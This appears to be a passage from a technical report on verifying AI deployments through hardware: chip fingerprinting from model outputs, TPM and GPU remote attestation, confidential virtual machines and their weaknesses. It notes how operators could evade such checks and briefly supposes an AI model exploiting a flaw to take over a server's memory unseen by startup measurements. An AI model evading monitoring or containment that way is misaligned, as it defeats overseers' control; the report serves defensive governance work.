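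Software written for a particular chip can cause much bigger changes than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A separate fault in the TPU compiler could drop the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code returned correct results on CPUs.

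Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults affected the quality of answers, and nothing in the account suggests that they weakened Claude's refusals. Still, they show that careful testing can miss a failure that affects only some of the machines serving a model.

### Inferring the chip from the answers

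If chips leave traces in a model's outputs, a customer may be able to use them to identify the chip. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, trained a classifier on the output probabilities of a known language model. The classifier had to distinguish 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the model. With 256 requests, it was right 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. In a more realistic test on cloud servers, it reached 99.1 percent on 16 combinations.

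The method is much less accurate when the model is unknown. When identifying only the number format of unfamiliar language models, the classifier scored between 22.7 and 60.3 percent, while guessing would score 25 percent. Some chips are also too similar to tell apart. The RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti behaved identically in the tests on vision models.

Many services return text without probabilities, but Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) found in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* that text alone can be enough to identify the GPU type. They collected answers from 30 systems, built from different software and three types of GPU, using prompts likely to produce near-ties between possible next tokens, such as yes-or-no questions. At temperature zero, their method identified the GPU type every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough for all the components together.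 Average accuracy for the GPU fell to 78 percent at temperature 0.3 and 58 percent at 0.9, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

At temperature zero, the classifier only has to match answers it has already seen from the same systems, so its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The tester must also know the model and build a reference system for every candidate, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An operator could hinder the test by adding noise to the model or limiting the number of prompts. A dishonest operator who recognised the unusual test prompts might send only those to the promised chip. Outputs are therefore useful evidence about a careless or mildly dishonest operator, but much weaker evidence about a determined one.

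*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, notes that floating-point differences reveal the model of GPU but do not distinguish one GPU from another of the same model. An operator could therefore move the work to an identical chip elsewhere without changing those differences.

An auditor who already knows the type of GPU can check its computations more exactly. Badash and colleagues worked out how the Tensor Cores in three generations of Nvidia GPUs add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces the cores' matrix multiplications on an ordinary CPU. The results matched bit for bit in all their tests. Without such a program, an auditor who repeats a computation has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest provider could hide a change within that tolerance. The program covers only matrix multiplication, which is most but not all of what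 a language model computes.

### Matching the test to the deployment

A safety test is evidence about the hardware and software it ran on. Kadadekar recommends "exact-stack validation", which means testing refusals with the same batch setting and low-level routines that the deployed service will use. Based on these findings, a test record should include at least the GPU model, the number of GPUs, any division of a chip into slices, the number format, the versions of the serving software and compiler, and the batch settings.

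It should also include the full text the model received. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt. When their runs extended past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6 percent of problems appear to differ between GPUs, so they had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

Matching the hardware is a weak way to discover a planted backdoor, because a tester using the right GPU would still have to try the one picture the attacker chose. Matching the hardware is more useful after something has gone wrong. An investigator who replays the suspicious input on a different type of chip may see the correct answer and wrongly dismiss the report.

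An exact match is hard to maintain in a busy service, where the batch size changes with the number of users. Fixing the order of addition can remove much of this problem. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases on an H100, 22 changed their result with the standard software, but none did with an option that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order across three GPU generations. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still gave a different result, because of a part of the model they had not rewritten. Their method does not use the Tensor Cores, the GPU's fastest circuits for this work.

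A developer can also test the deployed service directly. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic committed to running its quality evaluations continuously on production systems, which avoids having to build a matching copy of them. A regulator or customer usually can't see how the service is configured and has to trust the operator's description, unless remote attestation can prove which type of GPU is deployed.

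## How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report that consists mainly of measurements. A measurement is a hash of a piece of code or a group of settings, and the machine records it before running the code. The person checking the report compares each measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that the expected code would produce. The reference value usually comes from the manufacturer or the software's author.

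No earlier code can measure the code that takes the first measurement. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a design for routers and similar equipment with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip that Parno examined. The design has three roots of trust: the code that takes the first measurement, the storage that holds the results, and the function that reports them. Attestation cannot test any of the three, so the checker relies on someone's assurance, normally the manufacturer's.

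### Secure boot, encryption and audits

Secure boot stops a machine from starting unapproved code. Each stage of startup checks the signature on the next stage against keys stored in the machine, and halts if the signature is missing or wrong. This protects the machine but gives a distant regulator no information, and an operator with access to the firmware menu can often turn it off or add new keys. Attestation records whatever the machine starts, approved or not, but doesn't block anything. On many machines, one of the TPM's registers records the secure boot keys and settings, so a checker can use attestation to find out whether secure boot was on.

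An encrypted connection prevents outsiders from reading data, but the machine at the other end may still be running altered software. Data owners can use attestation to decide which machines get the key to their encrypted data. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to keep its customers from copying a machine learning model. The customer's device holds the model in encrypted form, and the manufacturer sends the key only after the device passes attestation.

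Auditors examine a program or an organisation and judge whether it is acceptable. A hash cannot replace that judgement, but attestation can show whether the operator installed the version of a program that the auditors approved, which they could not otherwise know. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM specifications, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash only becomes meaningful when it is tied to something like an audit.

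### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document rather than a standard. It names the roles and the information that passes between them but does not prescribe a message format. The right-hand column applies the roles to a regulator inspecting an AI server.

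| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A checking service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The authors of the firmware and operating system |
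| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging the evidence | The regulator's technical staff |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on the result | The regulator's management |

One organisation can fill several roles, which sometimes defeats the purpose of attestation. Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* (2026), a page from a security practitioner's blog, points out that customers still have to trust their cloud provider if it both runs the server and verifies the server's attestation. Intel sells a verification service that is independent of the cloud provider, which helps against a dishonest provider. But a customer who uses it to check an Intel processor depends on Intel for both the chip and its verification.

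### From startup to verdict

Before the machine leaves the factory, the manufacturer gives it an attestation key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Ideally the chip generates the key itself, so that no copy ever exists outside the chip. The rest of the process has eight steps.

1. When the machine starts, the root-of-trust code hashes the next stage, adds the hash to a register in the TPM, and writes an entry in a log. It then starts that stage, which does the same for the one after it.
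2. Later, the verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted and that the verifier uses only once.
3. The TPM combines the nonce with the current register values and signs them with the attestation key. Engineers call the signed result a quote.
4. The machine sends the verifier the quote, the log and its certificates.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to a manufacturer's key that it already accepts. It also checks that no issuer has revoked a certificate, for example because a key leaked.
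6. The verifier compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. An old quote contains an old nonce, so the operator cannot save a good quote and send it again later.
7. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log, compares them with the signed ones, and then compares the measurements in the log with the reference values.
8. The verifier applies its policy and issues a result.

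The policy is needed because a list of hashes does not show what is acceptable. A verifier might allow two versions of the firmware but reject a third that has a known flaw. Fedorkow and colleagues mention that some administrators would treat starting a machine from a removable drive as a security violation, and others as an authorised repair. Somebody also has to act on the result. As the Trusted Computing Group notes, a verifier has no effect on security if it only writes its results to a log that nobody reads.

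A compromised machine could try to pass by forwarding the nonce to a clean machine and returning that machine's quote. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues give each device a separate identity key for setting up its connection with the verifier. The certificates for the identity key and the attestation key must carry the same serial number, so the numbers would differ if the quote came from another device. The keys are separate because the identity key signs any number the verifier sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a fabricated quote.

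This partly solves the problem Parno raised, that a genuine TPM may not be in the machine being inspected. But someone who moves the TPM to a counterfeit machine moves both keys with it. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend that the owner physically protect the device, but that is little help to a regulator who suspects the owner.

### A worked example of the chained hash

A TPM register holds only one hash, but a machine may take thousands of measurements. The TPM therefore combines each new measurement with the value already in the register:

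new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. Programs can add to a register this way, but they cannot write a value of their choice into it.

A toy hash makes the calculation simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose all values have two digits, and H joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the machine has three boot stages: firmware, a boot loader (the program that finds and starts the operating system) and the operating system's kernel.

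| Stage | Measurement | Joined number | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 31 | 0031 | 31 |
| Boot loader | 58 | 3158 | 54 |
| Kernel | 12 | 5412 | 77 |

A verifier that expects these three stages in this order expects a final value of 77. Changing a stage or the order of the stages gives a different result:

| Startup | Register after each stage |
|---|---|
| As expected | 31, 54, 77 |
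| Altered boot loader, with measurement 83 | 31, 79, 55 |
| Kernel measured before the boot loader | 31, 08, 82 |

In the second case, the firmware adds 83 to the register before the altered boot loader runs. The altered boot loader can then replace 83 in the log with the original boot loader's 58. But the verifier would calculate 77 from the false log and find 55 in the signed quote.

The boot loader could also try to return the register to 77 by recording a false measurement for the kernel. With the toy hash, it can find one that works by trying fewer than a hundred numbers. The register holds 79, and appending 34 gives 7934, which leaves a remainder of 77. With a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, it would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on average, or roughly 10⁷⁷. That is far beyond any computer, so in practice later code cannot restore the earlier value.

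This works only if nothing can clear the register while the machine is running. Otherwise the altered boot loader could set it to 00 and add 31, 58 and 12 itself. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that any reset of the register also runs the root-of-trust code again, which measures everything from the beginning.

The security of attestation also depends on the hash function. TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, and researchers have found ways to make two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. If someone made a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash, a verifier could not tell which one the machine had loaded. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

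### What a valid report supports

A valid report shows only that a holder of the attestation key signed these register values after the verifier sent its nonce and before it received the report. If the key is still secret and the roots of trust are sound, the verifier can also conclude that a particular genuine chip recorded these measurements at some point since it last started.

The nonce shows when the chip signed the values, but not when the machine took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a value may be much older than its signature. For example, a server that has been running for six months can return a one-second-old quote with measurements from six months ago.

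Remote attestation does not show whether code is safe, since a program with a serious flaw can still match its reference value. Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to decide whether a known piece of software is right for the job. They also warn that insiders can alter code before the supplier calculates the reference value, in which case the altered code will match. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that an unexplained hash offers no meaningful protection if a government forces a cloud provider to install a compromised version.

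Measurements taken at startup do not detect later changes to memory. If an AI model exploits a flaw in a running program to take over the operating system's memory, the registers still hold the startup measurements, and the next quote reports the same measurements as the last. Asking for a new quote every minute would not help, because the TPM would sign the same values with a new nonce. Linux can also measure programs when the operating system launches them, which covers part of what happens after startup. But Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of memory outside their design and describe it as a problem that many researchers are still working on. Restarting the machine removes an intruder that exists only in memory, and the new measurements may expose one that has altered the startup files.

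Attestation does not cover anything the machine did not measure. In the earlier example of a server with a hidden port B, attestation would reveal the firmware setting that hides the port only if the firmware measures that setting and the verifier knows what it should be. The main processor's record may also omit the baseboard management controller's firmware. A program loads the model's weights after startup, so they are also missing unless someone arranges to measure them. Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly exclude a device's location and connectivity. This is a large omission for a containment check, because a machine can produce a perfect quote while a cable connects it to the internet.

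### The shortage of reference values

The verifier often doesn't know which measurements to expect. Unmitigated Risk states that there has never been a public database of correct TPM measurements, although TPMs are in nearly every business laptop and server.

One reason is the number of valid combinations of register values. The blog considers machines of the same model with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three versions of the temporary file system used at startup, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. Five such models would have 360, and every update adds more. Devices also do not always start in the same sequence, so the order of measurements can vary, which changes the final value even when all the software is correct.

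Verifiers can avoid much of this by checking each entry in the log separately. In the blog's example, that requires 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 reference values instead of 72, and the order no longer matters. According to the blog, the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft all work from the log instead of matching complete register values. But the hash does not cover the text describing each log entry, so someone can change the description without affecting the register. Many firmware entries also use undocumented formats, and some of Intel's measurement methods are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

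The verifier still needs a source for its twelve values. Fedorkow and colleagues require software suppliers to publish signed reference values, but this binds only suppliers who choose to follow their document, and Unmitigated Risk says most manufacturers do not publish any. Companies instead start a machine they believe to be clean and copy its measurements. This is reasonable for a company that wants to notice changes in its own servers, but it is a poor method for a regulator, who would be comparing an operator's machines with values supplied by the same operator.

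The blog's author has built such systems and supports the technology, which makes the complaint somewhat credible, though the claim about most manufacturers is based on experience, not a survey. The standards are improving. The IETF's list of documents in progress, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes one that adds detail on reference values to RFC 9334, because the topic was outside the working group's charter when it wrote the RFC.

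The Trusted Computing Group proposes sharing the work. A supplier could undergo one trusted audit for all cloud customers, instead of each customer paying for its own. Operators could also publish the programs they deploy and list them in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly change. The log makes it hard for an operator to hide a malicious version after deploying it, though it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the program. Publishing the programs would also let outsiders calculate many of the reference values themselves.

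Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple publishes every production version of the software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices, to a transparency log. Users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry in the log. Apple controls the whole system, but an ordinary server has firmware from several companies, which would all have to cooperate to do the same. The difficulty for large AI clusters may fall somewhere in between, since an operator can run the same software on thousands of identical machines.

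The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result could lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions, and that AI supercomputers need almost every component to work. An operator who gets frequent false alarms has a strong incentive to loosen the attestation policy, which can make attestation weaker.

### From the TPM to confidential virtual machines

Manufacturers began shipping TPMs in 2003, mainly to detect malicious software that starts before the operating system. A TPM records what a machine loads, but it does not isolate programs from one another. A customer who relies on a TPM's quote therefore has to trust all the software in the boot chain, including the operating system that the operator controls.

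A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel introduced a well-known version, SGX, in 2015. A program puts its sensitive part in a protected area of memory called an enclave. The processor hashes the code it loads there, and the same program always gives the same hash, which mostly solves the problem of knowing which hash to expect. But developers had to split their programs in two, and the first enclaves had only 128 megabytes of memory, far too little for a large AI model.

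AMD started encrypting the memory of whole virtual machines in 2016, and Intel later introduced a similar technology called TDX. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, so customers can use ordinary programs without splitting them into trusted and untrusted parts. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the result. The host's operating system and BIOS can't read or change what is inside, so the customer doesn't have to trust them.

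But the protected area now contains a complete operating system, so there is more code to measure and there are more flaws that an intruder could use after launch. Many cloud providers also give virtual machines a virtual TPM, which is a program rather than a separate chip. Its quotes are only as reliable as the software and hardware that run it, so a verifier needs evidence about those too.

A TEE protects a program from the machine around it, but does not stop the program from doing harm outside the TEE. An AI model in a confidential virtual machine can still use any network connection its operator provides. The CPU's protection also does not cover the GPUs, for which Nvidia has added its own form of attestation.

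## What attestation says about a GPU, its server and the model

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign reports about themselves. A regulator who receives one can learn what type of chip signed it and which firmware the chip loaded, but not which AI model the chip is running. Identifying the model takes further evidence from the CPU's side of the server, and someone has to link that evidence to the GPU's report.

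Nvidia introduced this feature with the H100, the first chip of its Hopper generation. The company publishes overviews but keeps much of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how the feature works by recording the traffic between an H100 and Nvidia's drivers and comparing it with Nvidia's patents and documents. Parts of the paper's account are therefore inference. For example, Nvidia's patents and one of its talks differ on which of the GPU's internal processors produces the report.

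### From the chip to the verdict

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each GPU has a different key, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks and loads the first piece of replaceable firmware.
3. The GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It uses the fused key to sign a certificate for this new key.
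4. A verifier program in the server's confidential virtual machine collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, for the attestation key and the device. The other three come from the driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
6. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
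7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.
8. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

Step 3 ties the signature to the firmware, because altered firmware would produce a different attestation key from the approved version's. In step 5, the verifier discards the root certificate it got from the driver and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a set of false certificates beneath it.

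A distant regulator can't rely on a verdict from a program on the operator's machine without first checking that program. Nvidia also runs a remote service that examines the same evidence and returns a signed result. Intel's verification service normally calls this remote service to check GPUs. According to Intel (2026), Intel's service can use a locally installed Nvidia verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. Either way, the customer depends on Nvidia for both the chip and its verification.

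### Weaknesses between the CPU and the GPU

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory, so the GPU can't read it directly. The driver encrypts data inside the virtual machine and copies it to unprotected memory that both can reach. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls this shared area a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer into its own protected memory and decrypts it. An operator who controls the host can read and change anything in the buffer, so the protection depends on encrypting and signing everything that matters.

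Gu and colleagues found that the driver and an H100 derive 44 separate keys for this traffic. They identified six kinds of traffic and looked for information that remained exposed:

| Traffic | What the operator could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but some surrounding data is readable. By changing it, an operator might reorder, repeat or skip commands |
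| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but the timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Notices of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but a visible counter shows when a new notice arrives |
| Management of memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Most of the traffic is encrypted, but the queue that sets it up is exposed. Signatures may still stop altered commands |
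| Commands to erase GPU memory | The commands are signed but readable, and an operator could tamper with the signal that erasure is complete |
| AI programs, model weights and user data | Unknown, because the Nvidia software that handles them is closed |

All of this requires control of the host, which an operator has. The researchers did not recover any encrypted contents from the five kinds of traffic they could examine, and they reported all their findings to Nvidia. The last row matters most for AI. The researchers saw Nvidia's software fetch keys for this traffic and reasoned that it should encrypt the weights and data, but they could not confirm how it does so.

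They also tried to read the GPU's control registers from the host. In the GPU's ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the addresses returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 addresses (0.02 percent) did. This is strong evidence that the firewall works, but no public documentation explains what the remaining registers do or why they have to be accessible.

An H100 with all these weaknesses would still pass attestation, because they are part of the approved firmware and drivers.

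### What the GPU's report leaves out

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Intel's documentation includes a sample result for a GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, which lists the type of chip, an identifier for the device, and the driver and firmware versions. It also shows that debugging is off, that secure boot is on and that the measurements match. A tester could use this result to check whether a deployed service uses the same type of GPU as a safety test. But the sample has no entry for a program or a model. The GPU receives both as data after it has started, so two identical GPUs running different models could produce the same measurements.

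A GPU's attestation report identifies the driver's version and measures the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU, but it does not show that the driver is unaltered. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) warns that a malicious driver could interfere when the CPU and GPU agree on their encryption keys. A verifier therefore also needs evidence from the CPU about the driver.

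On an Intel server with TDX, the evidence is a signed quote about the confidential virtual machine. It contains measurements of four kinds:

- the TDX module, Intel's software that isolates the virtual machine from the host
- the virtual machine's own firmware
- four registers that work like those of a TPM and record what loads afterwards, such as the operating system's kernel
- 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes, usually with a nonce or a hash

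The last item isn't really a measurement, but it is what makes it possible to join the two reports.

Intel's verification service can combine the CPU and GPU checks. A program in the virtual machine collects the CPU's quote and the GPU's report and sends them to Intel. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, and returns one signed result with separate parts for the CPU and GPU. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no result. Intel also accepts a GPU report alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution.

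### A test on Google Cloud

CENSUS, a security company, tried to attest both an Intel CPU and an Nvidia H100 in an early-access Google Cloud machine in spring 2025. Intel's joint service did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the team joined the two reports itself:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine.
2. The server creates a new certificate for its encrypted connections. It requests a CPU quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
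3. The client checks the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and continues only if the server presents the same certificate.
5. The server has the GPU attested and returns the result over this connection. The client checks it with Nvidia's service.
6. The client sends its work over the same connection.

Because the CPU signed the certificate's hash, the client can verify that the GPU result came from the virtual machine it has just checked. The client still has to trust the software in that virtual machine not to pass on a GPU report from another machine. The server also chooses the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client has to trust the server's code to ensure that the report is fresh.

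The certificates led back to Intel, as expected, and Nvidia's service verified the GPU. The team prepared its own Ubuntu system, and at least one of the four registers matched the predicted value. The team did not try to predict another register, which is harder because its value can vary.

The team could trace only some of the measurements back to source code. Intel publishes the source of the program that signs the quotes, with build instructions. The team rebuilt one version and got the same hash, so anyone can inspect the code behind that hash. The team found no official way to do this for the TDX module. For the virtual machine's firmware, Google provides a tool that can reproduce the measurement from a signed copy, but it does not publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine runs Google's firmware, but needs to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

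This is a serious gap because the TDX module keeps the host out of the virtual machine. A verifier can compare the module's hash with the one Intel expects, but a match only shows that Intel approved the module. CENSUS also points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore put a valid signature on an altered quote, although CENSUS considers this unlikely.

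The test covered one early product on one cloud, and some of the problems it found may be gone. By June 2026, Intel's documentation described joint attestation on customers' own hardware and on certain cloud providers.

### From the server to the model

The CPU's quote can cover a model's weights if a program in the virtual machine measures them. Suppose a regulator has approved a set of weights and knows their hash. A loader program, which the virtual machine has already measured, reads the weights file into protected memory and hashes it. The loader adds the hash to one of the four registers and then copies the same data to the GPU. The next quote includes the updated register, which the regulator can compare with the expected value.

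The quote proves only that the virtual machine recorded the approved hash. A loader could record that hash and then load a different model, so the regulator must also check the loader's own measurement. Even a loader designed to load the approved model has to hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and reads it again later, the operator could replace the file in between.

A match applies only to the exact weights that were hashed. Converting them to another number format changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. The operator can still change the model's instructions or connect new tools without changing the hash. If the regulator cares about those, the virtual machine has to measure them too.

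A model's owner can use encryption to similar effect. CENSUS describes two ways to manage the key to an encrypted disk, and both would work for a disk that holds model weights. In the first, an outside service releases the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation, and can later refuse to release it again. This requires a network connection, which is awkward for a machine that is supposed to have none. In the second, the virtual machine creates the key itself and can recover it only while its measurements stay the same. This needs no connection, but nobody outside can withdraw the key. Both methods control which machines can read the weights, but a machine with the key could still run other models too.

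The regulator also needs to know what the hashes of the loader and the rest of the software stand for. A transparency log, like the one Apple keeps for Private Cloud Compute, can supply this if each entry gives the hash, the source code and the reviewer's name. The log is much more useful if outsiders can rebuild the software and get the same hash, which CENSUS managed for only part of Intel's code. The developer of a secret model could publish the hash of the weights without the weights themselves. Outsiders could then tell whether the model had changed, but would have to rely on an auditor to find out what it does.

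Each of these links supplies something that the others cannot:

| Missing link | What the regulator no longer knows |
|---|---|
| The GPU's certificates | Whether a genuine Nvidia chip signed the report |
| Nvidia's reference values | Whether the GPU's firmware is an approved version |
| The CPU's quote | Which driver, operating system and loader control the GPU |
| The join between the reports | Whether the GPU result came from the virtual machine that the CPU measured |
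| The hash of the weights | Which model the loader read |
| The public log | What the software hashes stand for, and whether other people have been given the same versions |

The complete chain shows that an approved loader put a particular model on a genuine GPU. It doesn't show that this is the operator's only copy of the model, or that the operator has no other GPUs.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

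Data in an H100's own memory is not encrypted while the GPU works on it. Gu and colleagues explain that a firewall keeps the host out of the protected part of this memory. The memory chips are also in the same package as the GPU, so reading them physically would be difficult and could easily destroy the device. Nvidia does not claim to protect against such an attack.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. At first, Hopper's confidential mode could give a virtual machine only one GPU. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe. According to its release notes, one virtual machine in this mode can use eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply accepts that a physical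 attacker could read this unencrypted traffic, but adds that the necessary equipment may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. Getting it would probably be easier for a government with its own laboratories, which a regulator might worry about, than for a technician, whom a customer might worry about.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes data in Blackwell's memory as encrypted. But Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and assumed the security worked, so their paper is weak evidence that Blackwell's memory is better protected than Hopper's.

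Blackwell could also eventually do without the bounce buffer that Hopper relies on. Under a newer standard, a virtual machine can let a GPU it has checked read its private memory directly, over an encrypted connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used the bounce buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the encrypted connection in February 2026.

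Nvidia promises that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will protect a whole rack at once. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts data on its fast links and provides hardware attestation, and names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. A single attestation for the whole rack would suit large models much better than separate reports from dozens of chips. These are still the manufacturer's claims, though, and the studies by Gu and by Asad and their colleagues used earlier chips.

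### The cost in speed

An operator will be more willing to turn on these protections if they don't slow the machine down much. Asad and Grunseid measured the difference on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each task with the protections on and off, using the same GPUs and identical files. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they also publish the unfavourable results:

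| Task | Cost of the protections |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with modified software | Under 1 percent as the number of requests varied, but up to 6.5 percent for some text lengths |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5 percent |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3 percent |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14 percent |
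| Running a model on one GPU, with unmodified software | 34 to 39 percent |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13 percent |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | About 24 percent |

The protections hardly slow the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions, because each one has to cross the encrypted channel. Sending an instruction took 3.45 microseconds without the protections and 15.7 with them, a difference of 12.25. In one test with ordinary software, the CPU sent about 185 instructions for each new token, which should add about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured time per token rose by almost exactly that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending many instructions as one bundle.

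The slowdown from encrypting the links between GPUs is harder to avoid. Asad and Grunseid found that the links ran roughly 10 to 18 percent slower and that small messages took about four times as long. Training slows more than ordinary use because the GPUs exchange so much data. However, someone replying in another forum discussion, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, claims that performance will not suffer because Blackwell has special circuits for this encryption.

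The low figures for ordinary use agree reasonably well with other results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Nvidia reports minimal losses in its own tests on Blackwell.

Training is the harder case for a regulator. A loss of 10 percent or more on a very expensive training run gives a developer good reason to object. The loss on a large run is also unknown, because Asad and Grunseid used only one server. The protections stop a GPU from exchanging data directly with a network card, as it usually would, so traffic between servers must take a slower route through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower this route is, or how long attestation takes.

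### Large clusters and other manufacturers' chips

Intel's joint service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, which is enough for a typical server. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 requests. Someone would then have to combine the results and check that no device is missing or appears twice.

Missing devices are the bigger problem, because a GPU can't fail attestation if nobody requests a report from it. Intel offers its collecting program in several programming languages. The C version stops with an error if the server contains any GPU of an unsupported type. The Go version is documented only as collecting evidence from all supported GPUs, so a customer might not be told about an unsupported one. An error is inconvenient in a cluster with a few old GPUs, but it is better for verification than a clean result that omits them. Neither version can report a GPU that the firmware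 hides from the operating system, so the regulator needs a separate count of the devices in the building.

Nvidia's certificates and reference values cannot be used to verify accelerators from AMD, Google or Amazon. For each type of chip, the regulator needs a secret key inside the device, a certificate for that key, a way to check for revocation, and published reference values. Attestation of a CPU does not provide these for the accelerator next to it. AMD's SEV technology, for example, can attest a confidential virtual machine that uses an Nvidia GPU, but this is no evidence about AMD's own GPUs. A regulator has to check which of these four things the manufacturer provides for each product.

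Google and Amazon design accelerators and also run the data centres where customers use them. If Google attests its own chip in its own data centre, a customer has to trust Google as both manufacturer and operator, unless an outside party has examined the design or the reference values. An Nvidia GPU in the same data centre has a manufacturer that is independent of the operator.

Common standards make a mixed cluster easier to check. Nvidia's driver uses an industry-standard protocol to set up a secure session with the GPU, and the newer method for giving a device direct access to a virtual machine's memory is also an industry standard. Other manufacturers can adopt both. But a shared protocol only helps a verifier collect the reports. The verifier still needs separate reference values for each type of device. If one type has none, the verifier can't tell what firmware those devices are running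 or what part of the model's work they are doing.

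## How hardware can restrict a system, and how the restriction is confirmed

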